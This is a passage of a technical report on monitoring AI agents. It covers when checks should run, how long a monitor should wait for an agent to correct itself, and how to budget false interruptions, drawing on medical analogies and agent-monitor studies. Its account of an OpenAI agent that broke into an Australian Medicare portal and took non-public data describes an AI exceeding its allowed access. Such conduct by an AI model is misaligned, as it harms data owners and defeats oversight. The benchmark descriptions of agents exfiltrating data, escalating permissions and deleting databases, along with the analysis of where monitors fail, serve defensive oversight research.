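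Two of the Swedish cases show when a check during treatment can still limit harm. One patient was supposed to receive 110 mg of etoposide three times a day for three days but got 330 mg each time. A nurse became suspicious and withheld the third day's doses, which spared the patient a third of the overdose, though the patient still spent two weeks in hospital with anemia. In the other case, a pharmacist prepared a double dose of cisplatin, began to wonder about it that evening and called the hospital, but the patient had already received the drug and went deaf. A check partway through can limit the damage when an agent repeats an action, such as emailing customers one after another, but not when the damage comes from a single action that is already complete.

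### Checking during surgery and afterwards

Breast surgery allows a more direct comparison, because pathologists can examine the same tissue during the operation or after it. In a lumpectomy, the surgeon removes a tumor with a rim of surrounding tissue. If the edge of the removed tissue contains cancer, called a positive margin, some cancer probably remains in the patient, who may need a second operation. Pathologists usually embed the tissue in paraffin and examine it after surgery. For a frozen section, they freeze and examine samples while the patient is still on the operating table, so the surgeon can remove more tissue immediately if a margin is positive.

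Mayo Clinic routinely uses frozen sections at its hospital in Rochester, where the reoperation rate was 3.6%, compared with 13.2% in a national dataset. Mayo's rates did not differ significantly from the national rates for mastectomies or for lumpectomies on benign lumps, where margins matter less. That makes it less likely that better surgeons or healthier patients explain the gap, though it doesn't rule out other differences in how hospitals treat breast cancer.

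*Clinical outcomes of an intraoperative surgical margin assessment* reports a less favorable comparison within one hospital, which stopped using frozen sections and relied on the later examination alone. Margins were positive in 14.3% of patients with frozen sections and 16.9% without, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.24). Across the studies in *Evolution of Frozen Section in Carcinoma Breast*, a systematic review, the reduction in two-stage surgery ranged from 6.3% to 26.9%. Frozen sections probably prevent some second operations, but Mayo's result looks like the favorable end of what a hospital could expect.

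The quick check is also less accurate than the slow one. A meta-analysis cited in *Intraoperative Frozen Section Analysis for Margin Status in Breast Conserving Therapy* found that it had a sensitivity of 81% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The check adds a median of 20 minutes, according to *Margin Matters*, a review of techniques for checking margins. The review also describes a trial in which surgeons removed more tissue from 40 of 60 patients and achieved clean margins in 32 of those 40.

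These figures allow a rough estimate of the operating time needed to avoid one reoperation. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients would otherwise need a second operation, the low end of the 20–40% range in *Accuracy of frozen section in intraoperative margin assessment for breast-conserving surgery*, and that the error rates apply to patients rather than to single samples. Frozen sections would detect 162 of the 200 and miss 38. They would also lead surgeons to remove unnecessary tissue from 24 of the other 800. If removing more tissue succeeds four times in five, about 130 patients avoid a second operation. Checking all 1,000 patients takes 20,000 minutes, or about two and a half hours of operating time for each reoperation avoided.

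Whether interrupting the run to check is worth it depends on how much harder a mistake would be to correct later. Correcting a surgical mistake during the operation takes a few more minutes, but correcting it a week later means giving the patient another anesthetic. Similarly, when an agent has taken a server offline for maintenance, a wrong setting is easy to fix while the server is down. If a reviewer finds the mistake the next day, somebody has to interrupt the service again.

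A check during the work can supplement the one afterwards. The center that eventually dropped frozen sections had always confirmed them with the paraffin examination, which could find what the quick check had missed. *Margin Matters* notes that many centers no longer treat frozen sections as standard, so even a useful check may be dropped when the time it takes outweighs the reoperations it prevents.

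### Moving the trigger in AI Consult

In medicine, a decision can become hard to reverse before anyone has given a drug or made an incision. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, learned this while developing AI Consult, a language model that reads clinicians' notes during a visit and points out likely errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the designers decided when to run the model.

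The 2024 version ran only when the clinician clicked a button and chose which part of the visit to ask about. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes the limited use to clinicians having to ask for help and to the interruption this caused in the visit. OpenAI supplied the model and helped pay for the study. A check that people must request can also miss mistakes they don't suspect.

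For the next version, Penda wanted the model to review every visit automatically. The designers first considered running it when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the notes would be fairly complete, and the patient would not yet have taken any medicine. But in testing, clinicians had often already explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back, so a correct warning was less useful than it would have been a few minutes earlier.

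After several attempts, Penda set the tool to run when the clinician left one of five fields in the record after typing in it: chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications. The model receives everything written up to that point, so it can flag a problem with the diagnosis before the clinician has chosen a treatment, and a problem with the treatment before the patient hears about it. The tool interrupts only for the most serious concerns.

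Running the model too early also caused trouble, because unfinished notes look like bad notes. In one version, a warning about an earlier field could appear while the clinician was typing in the next one. When the clinician acknowledged the warning, the software acted as if they had left the current field and sent the half-written notes for review. That could trigger another warning, and the cycle could repeat. The engineers stopped this by no longer running the model when a clinician acknowledged a warning.

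A slow monitor can also make a well-placed check arrive too late. Penda used GPT-4o partly because it responded quickly. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better on difficult health questions, but Penda judged that advice had to arrive while the clinician could still use it.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. The study did not compare one trigger with another, so the evidence for the final position comes from what clinicians and designers experienced in testing.

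An agent doesn't feel awkward about changing its mind, but its users may already be relying on what it has told them. If a customer-service agent says a refund has gone through before it issues the payment, a check at the payment step is too late to prevent the false statement, so the monitor has to check the message before it is sent. The record fields also suggest checking work in complete units, such as a finished plan or a full set of edits, because a half-written script may look faulty only because the agent is still writing it.

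### Early and late flags on misbehaving agents

Most tests of agent monitors count a flag as correct wherever in the run it comes. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) also measures when the flag comes. It uses 9,429 trajectories of coding agents, which language models wrote from 127 incident patterns. In some, the agent departs from its assigned task in a harmful way, for example by copying secret data, giving itself extra permissions or deleting a database. People with security experience reviewed the labels marking the step where each harmful run goes wrong.

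If that step is *s*, the early intervention rate is

(harmful runs first flagged from step *s* to step *s* + 3) / (all harmful runs flagged)

A flag before step *s* gets no credit, because the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong. The monitors received one step at a time and judged each proposed action before it ran. The main test used 108 harmful runs and 108 sound ones, based on incident patterns not used to develop the monitors.

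| Monitor | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Early intervention rate | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| 23 kinds of policy rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 |
| Text patterns, then language model if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |

The text patterns flagged most of the harmful runs, but on average five steps before anything had gone wrong. A monitor that flagged every run at a random step would score 0.24, about the same as the text patterns. Many of those early flags would have stopped an agent doing legitimate work, for a reason unrelated to the later harm, yet counting by run makes them look like successes.

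Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors are unsuitable for oversight during a run, which is too broad if it includes all fixed rules. Dubey's rules spoiled no runs, because they tested facts such as totals. A wrong total is an error in any context, unlike a suspicious string of text, which can appear in harmless code.

The language model's results are less secure than they appear in the table. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, its sensitivity fell to 62%, its early intervention rate fell to 0.59 and its false-positive rate rose to 36.4%. The text patterns' false-positive rate fell to 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller set because the larger one used incident patterns that had also guided the monitors' development. This could well explain why the text patterns did better on the larger set, but it is less clear why the language model did so much worse. If 8.1%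 of runs are harmful, as in their full test collection, about 60% of the language model's flags would be correct at the smaller set's rates, but only about 13% at the larger set's rates.

The three-step allowance is also too long for irreversible actions. If an agent deletes a database at step 10, a flag at step 12 counts as early but comes too late to save the data. With a one-step allowance, the language model's early intervention rate on the larger set was 0.34. Multiplying that rate by the model's sensitivity shows that it flagged at most 21% of harmful runs in time to stop an irreversible action. On the smaller set, its typical flag came at exactly the harmful step. It flagged destructive actions within the allowance every time it detected them, but there were only about 18 such runs. Extra permissions were the hardest category, at 0.72, perhaps because a small change in permissions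 can look like ordinary troubleshooting.

More evidence did not always improve the timing. On the larger set, the model scored 0.52 with only the current step, 0.59 with the five steps before it and 0.55 with the entire record so far. It also did worse when the harm began late in the run (0.49) than when it began early (0.68). A longer record contains more relevant facts, but they are harder to find. A designer who delays a check to gather evidence should therefore give the monitor the recent steps and the facts that matter for the decision, such as the user's request and the action's target.

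*StepShield* measures when flags come but does not test what happens after someone acts on them. Its runs are short, at 3 to 20 steps, and cleaner than real logs. Its agents were following instructions to misbehave rather than making honest mistakes in a long task.

### Actions that later review cannot undo

Reversibility is one of three factors that Partnership on AI recommends using to decide how much checking an agent needs. The others are stakes, meaning how serious a failure would be, and affordances, meaning what the agent's design allows it to do. Stakes are low when an agent drafts a biography or schedules a meeting, and high when it handles financial data or changes critical code. An agent with fixed tools and a set workflow has limited affordances. One that chooses its own tools, plans at length and keeps a memory between sessions can fail in less obvious ways, and its mistakes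 can spread further. An error in that memory may affect later runs.

Some actions are reversible only under certain conditions, particularly when the agent works through another company's service. If a hotel booking has free cancellation until midnight, a review the next morning is too late. Partnership on AI recommends checks before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single check will catch everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. The framework is a set of expert judgments and has no formula for cases in which the factors conflict, such as a message that is trivial but can't be unsent.

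Reading data can be as irreversible as paying or deleting. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from documents released in the Australian parliament. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It also read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or deleted anything.

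OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. The company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for public tips, where staff found it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard of the matter nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

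The review led the agency to a weakness it could then repair. But it couldn't undo the agent's access to the data, and the agency spent almost three months unaware of the problem. A faster review would have shortened that period, though even the 30-minute review that OpenAI uses for its coding agents would probably have come after the agent had taken the data. To prevent the breach, a monitor would have had to block the request that exploited the portal. A check during the run might also have helped, because the failed attempt at the health institute was a sign that the agent was looking for data it had no permission to read.

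The table below shows whether to check common kinds of action before, during or after they happen. If an action fits more than one row and the harm would be serious, the earlier check should take priority.

| Kind of action | When to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages or the project's own files | After the run | The action does little harm, and a reviewer can compare the result with its sources |
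| Editing a draft, or code in a test environment | After the run, before release | The reviewer has the complete work and can still reject it |
| Finishing a plan, dataset or script that many later steps will use | During the run, once that piece is complete | Later steps would repeat the mistake |
| Changing a system that is temporarily offline | During the run, before the system restarts | Correcting the mistake later would mean a second interruption of service |
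| Repeating an action many times, such as emailing a list of customers | Before the first action, and during the run after a small batch | Stopping partway limits the damage |
| Taking several steps that are harmless alone but may be harmful together | During the run, and again afterwards | No single action reveals the problem |
| Booking or ordering through another company | Before the action, or afterwards if free cancellation lasts long enough | The agent's owner doesn't control whether the action is reversible |
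| Saving information to a memory that later runs will use | Before the action | One mistake could affect many runs |
| Requesting non-public data, or working around a refusal | Before the action | Nobody can undo the disclosure |
| Paying, publishing, sending a message, or deleting something without a backup | Before the action | Later review can only limit the consequences |

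## Deciding how long to let the agent correct itself

When an agent's mistake is still reversible, a monitor can wait before interrupting. The agent may fix the mistake itself, as it did in the flight search where it typed a city into the address bar. Waiting avoids an unnecessary interruption if the agent corrects itself but wastes time if it doesn't, so a designer needs to know how often agents correct their own errors and how long they take.

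### How often agents recover unaided

Duan and colleagues call this self-recovery, and in October 2026 they published ReInBench, a dataset for studying it. ReInBench contains 1,403 errors across 1,259 trajectories, of which 986 come from desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets or moving information between applications, and 273 from tasks on websites.

Two language models separately marked the step where each error began, the step where the agent showed it had noticed the error, and the step where it recovered. They also wrote down what would count as recovery, such as the right text appearing in the right field. Three researchers then independently checked every label. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole trajectory together and settled the labels by discussion. They could see the models' labels while checking, which may have swayed them.

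| Agent's model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Share self-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% |

Together, the three desktop agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors on their own. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks, and the slowest took 78. On web tasks, the median was three steps and the slowest was 48. Agents that noticed an error usually did so within about one step, but the time they then took to fix it varied much more.

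The web figure may be too low because the web trajectories came without screenshots, and the researchers counted a recovery only when the record contained evidence of it. The web agent also used a different model and different software, so the gap between 54.8% and 32.8% doesn't show that recovering from errors is harder on websites.

The differences between the desktop agents are more reliable because all three agents attempted the same tasks. On tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4%. Among the tasks where at least one agent corrected all its errors, all three did so in only 7.8%. A designer who changes the agent's model should therefore measure self-recovery again.

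### Predicting which errors will last

If a monitor had detected every error on the desktop tasks and interrupted each time, more than half of its interruptions would have been unnecessary because the agent would have corrected the error anyway. Some of these might still have saved the agent a long detour, but each would have risked spoiling a good run.

Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict which errors will last. Its input is the task's goal and up to five steps of the run, ending with the error. Several small classifiers, trained on past errors whose outcomes are known, estimate from the text and screenshots how likely the agent is to stay stuck. A language model also makes a yes-or-no prediction from the same steps. ReCoF combines the classifiers' estimates, using weights that depend on the language model's prediction, and applies a separate cutoff for each agent.

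The test set held 238 errors from desktop tasks, and 94 of them lasted to the end of the record. The published rates imply the following counts; ReCoF's are averages over five versions.

| Policy | Interruptions | Lasting errors caught | Unnecessary interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt at every error | 238 | 94 | 144 |
| Ask a language model whether the agent will recover | 77 | 51 | 26 |
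| ReCoF | 95 | 65 | 30 |

ReCoF avoids about four-fifths of the unnecessary interruptions but misses 29 of the 94 lasting errors. It misses 25% of them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41% for Kimi K2.5, though the last two figures are based on only 23 and 18 lasting errors. Simply asking a language model works surprisingly well. ReCoF, which is more complex, catches 14 more lasting errors but also makes four more unnecessary interruptions.

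In practice ReCoF would probably do worse, because the researchers gave it the step that contained the error. A deployed monitor has to find that step itself, and it will sometimes flag a correct step. ReCoF also makes only one prediction, when the error occurs. If it wrongly predicts a recovery and nothing checks again, the error continues to the end of the run.

### Whether self-recovery leads to finished tasks

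Waiting is worthwhile only if agents that recover go on to complete the task. Of 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they corrected every error, 18.0% of those where they corrected only some, and 20.6% of those where they corrected none. The gap between full recovery and none is weaker evidence for letting agents recover than it looks, because an easy task makes it easier both to fix a mistake and to finish. Correcting some errors went with no better a result than correcting none, but the runs with partial recovery had at least two errors each by definition and may have been messier.

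Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from correcting their errors. After an agent had corrected one error, it corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. If the agent were learning, interrupting it would deprive it of some useful practice. But it had already shown it could fix the first type of error, so a high success rate on that type would be expected even without learning.

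The bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody intervened in these runs. ReInBench shows which errors lasted, but not whether a monitor could have fixed them. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) reports an intervention. Its monitor watched coding agents for problems such as going back and forth between the same activities. When it found one, it rolled the agent back and told it what was wrong. Back-and-forth behavior fell by more than 90%, runs became shorter, and the agents solved more tasks.

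That result is compatible with waiting. The researchers started with 153 problem runs but tested the monitor only on the 86 in which the problem recurred when the agent tried the task again. This excluded the problems most likely to be one-off mistakes. It makes sense to interrupt an agent that reliably gets stuck in the same place, and a monitor can recognize a loop without predicting anything.

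The agents in ReInBench are also older than the best ones of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about 1.0 errors per run, compared with 1.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and corrected a larger share of them. If that trend has continued, current agents leave fewer errors for a monitor to catch, and there is more reason to wait before interrupting. The remaining errors could be harder, though, such as a misunderstanding of the request that nothing on the screen contradicts.

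### Clinicians who catch their own errors

Hospitals have good records of how quickly clinicians catch their own errors, but poor records of how often they do. The best records come from electronic ordering systems, which log when a clinician places an order and when the same clinician withdraws it. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a health system where clinicians placed 21.4 million orders in a year and withdrew 385,965 (1.8%) within 30 minutes. More than half of the withdrawals made within 12 hours came in the first 30 minutes.

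Clinicians may withdraw an order because it was a mistake or because a new test result changed the plan. To find the mistakes, Spector and colleagues look for orders that the clinician withdrew and quickly re-entered with one detail changed. When only the dose frequency had changed, interviews with clinicians confirmed 130 of 151 cases as errors. In a larger set of records, clinicians withdrew 13,186 such orders within half an hour. They withdrew 6,184 in the first five minutes, 2,376 in the next five, and only 637 in the last five, so most of the benefit of waiting comes early, as it does with the agents.

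These logs contain only the errors that clinicians caught, so they can't be used to work out what share went uncaught. A high count may also mean that someone makes many mistakes, not that they are good at catching them. In *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning*, students had 4% of their orders voided, compared with about 0.4% for physicians, probably because students made more mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected more errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 268 against 226, only because it made so many more. ReInBench avoids this problem with the hospital data because it also counts the errors that weren't corrected.

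Studies that observe clinicians directly are small. *Error Recovery in the Wilderness of ICU* (Patel, Shine and Almoosa, 2014) describes a pilot study that followed one senior physician, one doctor in training and one student through an intensive care unit. The senior physician corrected 15 of 18 errors detected, the trainee 8 of 13 and the student 2 of 8. With one person at each level, these figures are weak evidence for any particular correction rate. The research group's later definition of a corrected error also includes errors that a colleague corrects. In the group's laboratory tests, physicians working alone found fewer than half of the errors planted in a case.

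Experience also affects how quickly people correct errors. *Recovery at the edge of error* (Patel, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) found that experts corrected errors as soon as they detected them, while trainees were slower and mainly caught procedural mistakes. Among the three desktop agents, however, the stronger ones recovered more often but no faster, with all three taking a median of two steps.

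Little is known about how clinicians notice their mistakes. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, a review of studies that use ordering logs, describes the data on this as sparse. Kanse, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2006), in *Error recovery in a hospital pharmacy*, examined 31 near misses and concluded that extra checks were worthwhile, but that staff also needed support for improvising a recovery when no procedure covered the problem. They looked only at errors that somebody had caught, so their study doesn't give a recovery rate.

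Interruptions lead to errors in ordering drugs, as they did for the nurses in the simulated chemotherapy clinic. Spector and colleagues report that 80.6% of the wrong-patient orders they studied stemmed from an interruption, based on interviews with clinicians shortly after the errors.

Bedside alarms are a closer parallel to a monitor that waits, because manufacturers can build in a delay. Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016), in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, simulated blood-oxygen alarms on the records of 962 patients. When the alarm was set to sound after 15 seconds below 90% saturation, 70.7% of the episodes that triggered it ended within a minute of starting. Pierson, in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, summarizes an observational study in which researchers calculated that a 19-second delay would remove 67% of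 the alarms that staff ignored or that led to no effective action.

Some of these episodes were never real, because a patient's movement can disturb the sensor. A delay filters out false readings as well as problems that resolve on their own, and a waiting period for an agent should do the same. Lansdowne and colleagues warn that longer delays can slow the response to a patient who really is short of oxygen.

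### A waiting rule

A monitor can follow a simple rule that combines these findings. If the agent's next action is irreversible and depends on the error, the monitor blocks it at once. Otherwise it waits, checks after every step whether the error is still there, and intervenes if it lasts beyond a fixed limit.

To set the limit, let *h* be the chance that the agent corrects the error in the next step, given that it hasn't done so yet. Let *k* be the cost of an interruption the agent didn't need, and *c* the cost of leaving the error in place for one more step. Waiting another step saves *k* if the agent recovers and loses *c* if it doesn't, so by the same reasoning as the treatment threshold, it pays when

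h > c/(c + k)

For an irreversible action *c* is enormous, so the right-hand side is close to 1 and waiting never pays.

Suppose an agent makes 100 reversible errors and would correct 55 of them by itself, about half of those within two steps. These proportions match the desktop agents, but the step-by-step numbers below are invented. Suppose also that an unnecessary interruption wastes ten steps of work on average, including the runs it spoils, and each step of delay wastes one. Waiting is then better than interrupting while the chance of recovery in the next step is above 1/11, or about 9%.

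| Steps waited | Errors corrected in the latest step | Chance of correction in that step | Unnecessary interruptions | Total cost in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 55 | 550 |
| 1 | 15 | 15% | 40 | 485 |
| 2 | 13 | 15% | 27 | 427 |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 19 | 411 |
| 4 | 5 | 8% | 14 | 420 |
| 5 | 3 | 5% | 11 | 446 |

The best limit is three steps. Waiting three steps cuts unnecessary interruptions from 55 to 19, but each of the 45 errors the agent would never have corrected lasts three steps longer.

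Waiting without a limit wastes many steps because some recoveries take very long. Of the errors still present after five steps, 11 would clear up by themselves, and not interrupting those runs saves at most 110 steps. If the slowest recovery takes 78 steps, as it did on the desktop tasks, waiting for it means leaving the 45 lasting errors alone for another 73 steps each, or about 3,300 steps in all.

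The limit depends on the agent and the task. The web agent corrected only about 16% of its errors within three steps, or 5–6% per step. Under the same assumptions, the monitor should interrupt it immediately, unless its recoveries are concentrated in the first step. If an error on the desktop tasks spread into later work, so that each step of delay wasted three steps instead of one, the threshold would rise to 23% and waiting would no longer be worthwhile there either.

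An agent preparing supplier payments might copy a wrong account number into a draft at step 12. With a three-step limit, the monitor gives the agent until the end of step 15 to correct the number. If the agent compares the draft with the invoice at step 14 and fixes the error, the monitor doesn't interrupt. If the agent tries to submit the payment at step 14 instead, the monitor stops waiting and blocks the submission.

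The monitor should check the account number itself rather than wait for the agent to report a mistake. In 172 of the 725 recoveries in ReInBench (24%), the agent showed no sign of having noticed the error. The monitor should also keep counting if the same error returns. Duan and colleagues treat a recurrence as a new error, which is reasonable for a dataset, but a monitor that restarted its count each time might never interrupt an agent that keeps making and correcting the same mistake.

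Some monitors already work partly this way. *Cadence* (2026) describes LivePlan, which blocks a coding agent's next action when it detects a loop or a skipped phase of work, but lets the agent finish the current step before adding advice about a minor problem. Another system, Wink, inspects the trajectory while the agent keeps working, so its verdict may arrive a few steps late. Because the agent may have fixed the error by then, a monitor of this kind should check again before delivering a correction.

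## Setting the trigger and a budget for false interruptions

A monitor that checks after every step gets a new chance to be wrong each time. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, the share of sound runs it interrupts over *n* steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per step will wrongly flag 39.5% of sound 50-step runs, as mentioned earlier. If the agent is reliable, nearly all of the monitor's flags will be wrong. For example, if 20 of 1,000 runs are bad, a monitor with 90% sensitivity flags 18 of them, but it also flags about 387 of the 980 sound runs, so about 4% of its flags are correct.

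A false-interruption budget is the largest share of sound runs that a designer is willing to interrupt. With a budget of 5% and runs of 50 steps, the monitor can wrongly flag only about 0.1% of sound steps. The table shows other rates, with sensitivity held at 90%. This makes the lower rates look better than they are, because a stricter trigger usually misses more errors.

| Sound steps wrongly flagged | Sound runs interrupted, 50 steps | Sound runs interrupted, 500 steps | Correct flags, 50 steps, 2% bad runs |
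|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 22.2% | 91.8% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 27% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 79% |

A trigger that works well on short tasks can therefore be useless on long ones. Some researchers report the average number of steps between false alarms instead. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point where a model's text stops being faithful, treats an average of 100 steps as equivalent to a 1% rate per step. At that rate, about two in five 50-step runs would have at least one false alarm. Keeping that share to 5% requires an average of about 975 steps between false alarms.

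### When mistakes come in clusters

A monitor's mistakes are rarely independent. If it wrongly flags an unusual file format as an error, it will probably do so each time the agent opens such a file. Suppose it makes no mistakes in 90% of sound runs and wrongly flags 10% of the steps in the rest. The average is still 1% per step, but the monitor now interrupts only about 9.9% of sound runs, because most of its false flags fall in runs it has already interrupted.

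False alarms can also tend to fall in different runs, which raises the share of runs affected, but a 1% false-alarm rate per step can never affect more than 50% of 50-step runs. A rate of 0.1% per step likewise keeps that share within a 5% budget, however the false alarms are correlated. When they cluster in the same runs, though, the 0.1% limit is stricter than the budget requires, and the monitor misses errors it could have caught.

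It is better to measure whole runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that starts with past runs that ended well. The designer records the highest suspicion score in each run and sets the threshold so that only the allowed share of these runs would have crossed it. Each run's highest score already reflects the run's length and the correlation between its steps, so neither needs a separate correction.

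The procedure needs enough sound runs. If α is the budget and δ is the accepted risk that an unlucky sample gives too loose a threshold, the minimum is

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

If the designer sets a budget of interrupting 5% of sound runs and accepts a 5% chance of exceeding it, they need 59 sound runs to set the threshold. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest score among them. A 1% budget, with the same 5% chance of exceeding it, needs 299 sound runs.

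Sadhuka and colleagues compared several triggers on agents answering HotPotQA questions. After each tool call, a language model estimated how likely the agent was to succeed. The comparison allowed false alarms on up to 40% of sound runs, far more than most designers would accept. A trigger that fired whenever the estimate fell below 40% exceeded that allowance, flagging 60% of sound runs. A threshold from the whole-run procedure flagged only 12% of sound runs but caught just 36% of failing ones. E-valuator, which also learns how the estimates develop in good and bad runs, flagged 31% of sound runs and caught 78% of failing ones.

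*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found that on mathematics problems, a single threshold calibrated on whole solutions performed about as well as the more complex E-valuator and raised its correct alarms earlier, about halfway through. Sadhuka and colleagues had found E-valuator faster, at 5.5 steps on one set of problems against at least 6.8 for the alternatives. The results may conflict partly because Schirmer and colleagues averaged only over the failures each monitor caught, which can make a monitor that misses the hard cases look fast. The simple threshold is a reasonable place to start because it needs less data and is easy to understand.

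The quality of the score matters more than the choice between these methods. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, Schirmer and colleagues caught over 90% of wrong solutions with a separate model trained to grade each step, but only about half with the solving model's confidence in its own words. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) makes the same point about a similar procedure. A monitor that relies on a poor score can stay within the budget only with a threshold so lenient that it seldom acts.

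### Accumulating evidence in Learn then Bet

Instead of acting on one bad score, a monitor can wait until the signs of trouble add up. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, do this with simple rules. Each rule joins conditions with "and", for example that the current action has failed and that the agent has tried it before. The monitor fires at a step if any of its rules holds, but firing doesn't stop the run. It only changes a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1:

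Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × exp(λXₜ) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ))

Here Xₜ is 1 if the monitor fires at step *t* and 0 otherwise. The reference rate p₀ is the highest rate at which the designer expects the monitor to fire in a sound run, and the stake λ sets how much each step counts. The monitor intervenes when the evidence reaches 1/α, provided the run has passed the earliest permitted stop.

The formula describes a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at every step that the monitor will fire more often than p₀. If the chance of firing never exceeds p₀, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. With a threshold of 20, the monitor therefore interrupts at most 5% of such runs, however long they last.

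Suppose that p₀ is 0.1 and λ is ln 4. The denominator is 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so each firing multiplies the evidence by 4/1.3, or about 3.08, and each quiet step multiplies it by 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Three firings in a row bring it to about 29, past the threshold of 20. One quiet step in between isn't enough to prevent that:

| Step | Monitor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fires | 3.08 |
| 2 | Quiet | 2.37 |
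| 3 | Fires | 7.28 |
| 4 | Fires | 22.41 |

If the earliest permitted stop is step 10, the monitor keeps counting. Six quiet steps would bring the evidence down to about 4.6, and the run would continue. The delay gives the agent time to correct itself, and the evidence falls if it does.

If a monitor fires independently on 10% of steps, a trigger that acts on the first firing would interrupt 99.5% of sound 50-step runs. With the same monitor and firing rate, the evidence rule limits this to 5%, because the evidence tends to grow only when the monitor fires on more than about 19% of steps.

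Clustered mistakes make this rule worse, although they make a trigger that interrupts at the first firing look better. The bets are fair only if the chance of firing, given everything that has happened so far, stays at or below 10% at every step. A monitor that fires on every step of one sound run in ten and never in the others has an average firing rate of 10%. But the evidence passes 20 in every run where it fires, so the rule interrupts 10% of sound runs, twice the budget. Chen and colleagues allow for this by letting a set share of sound runs exceed the reference rate and adding that share to the bound.

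### Results on SWE-bench Lite

Chen and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 programming tasks from real problems in open-source software. The agent used Ministral 3 8B, a small language model. The researchers learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on the other 120. A language model suggested conditions, the researchers expanded these to a pool of 5,356, and a search produced seven rules. The threshold was 100, and the method could not stop a run before step 50.

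| | Stopped | Allowed to finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have failed | 29 | 69 | 98 |
| Would have succeeded | 3 | 19 | 22 |

The monitor stopped 3 of the 22 runs that would have succeeded (a false-positive rate of 13.64%) and 29 of the 98 that would have failed (a sensitivity of 29.59%). Stopping early saved 34.46% of the tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes. Among runs allowed to finish, the success rate was 21.59%, up from 18.33% without the monitor, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19. A policy that only stops runs can't make a failing run succeed, so its benefit is the computation it saves.

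The test included only 22 successful runs, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. The settings correspond to a budget of about 11%, which is within that range but doesn't allow for the rules having been learned from a small sample. The training data contained only 34 successful runs, fewer than the 59 that Sadhuka's procedure needs for a 5% budget.

About 91% of the stops by Chen's monitor were correct, but this is weak evidence that the monitor can detect failures, because 82% of the runs would have failed anyway. Its stops were correct 1.11 times as often as random stops would have been. If it kept its error rates with an agent that failed 20% of the time, about 35% of its stops would be correct. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that was even closer to chance. On one set of coding runs, 85.9% of its flags were correct, only 1.02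 times the rate expected by chance. On another set, it caught every failure, but 16% of its flags were correct, exactly the rate expected by chance.

The learned rules fired so often, even in successful runs, that the reference rate had to be 0.78. At the chosen stake, each step where a rule fired multiplied the evidence by only about 1.07, while each step without a firing multiplied it by 0.77. Even if a rule fired at every step, the evidence needed at least 73 steps to reach the 100 required to stop a run, so the ban on stopping before step 50 never made a difference.

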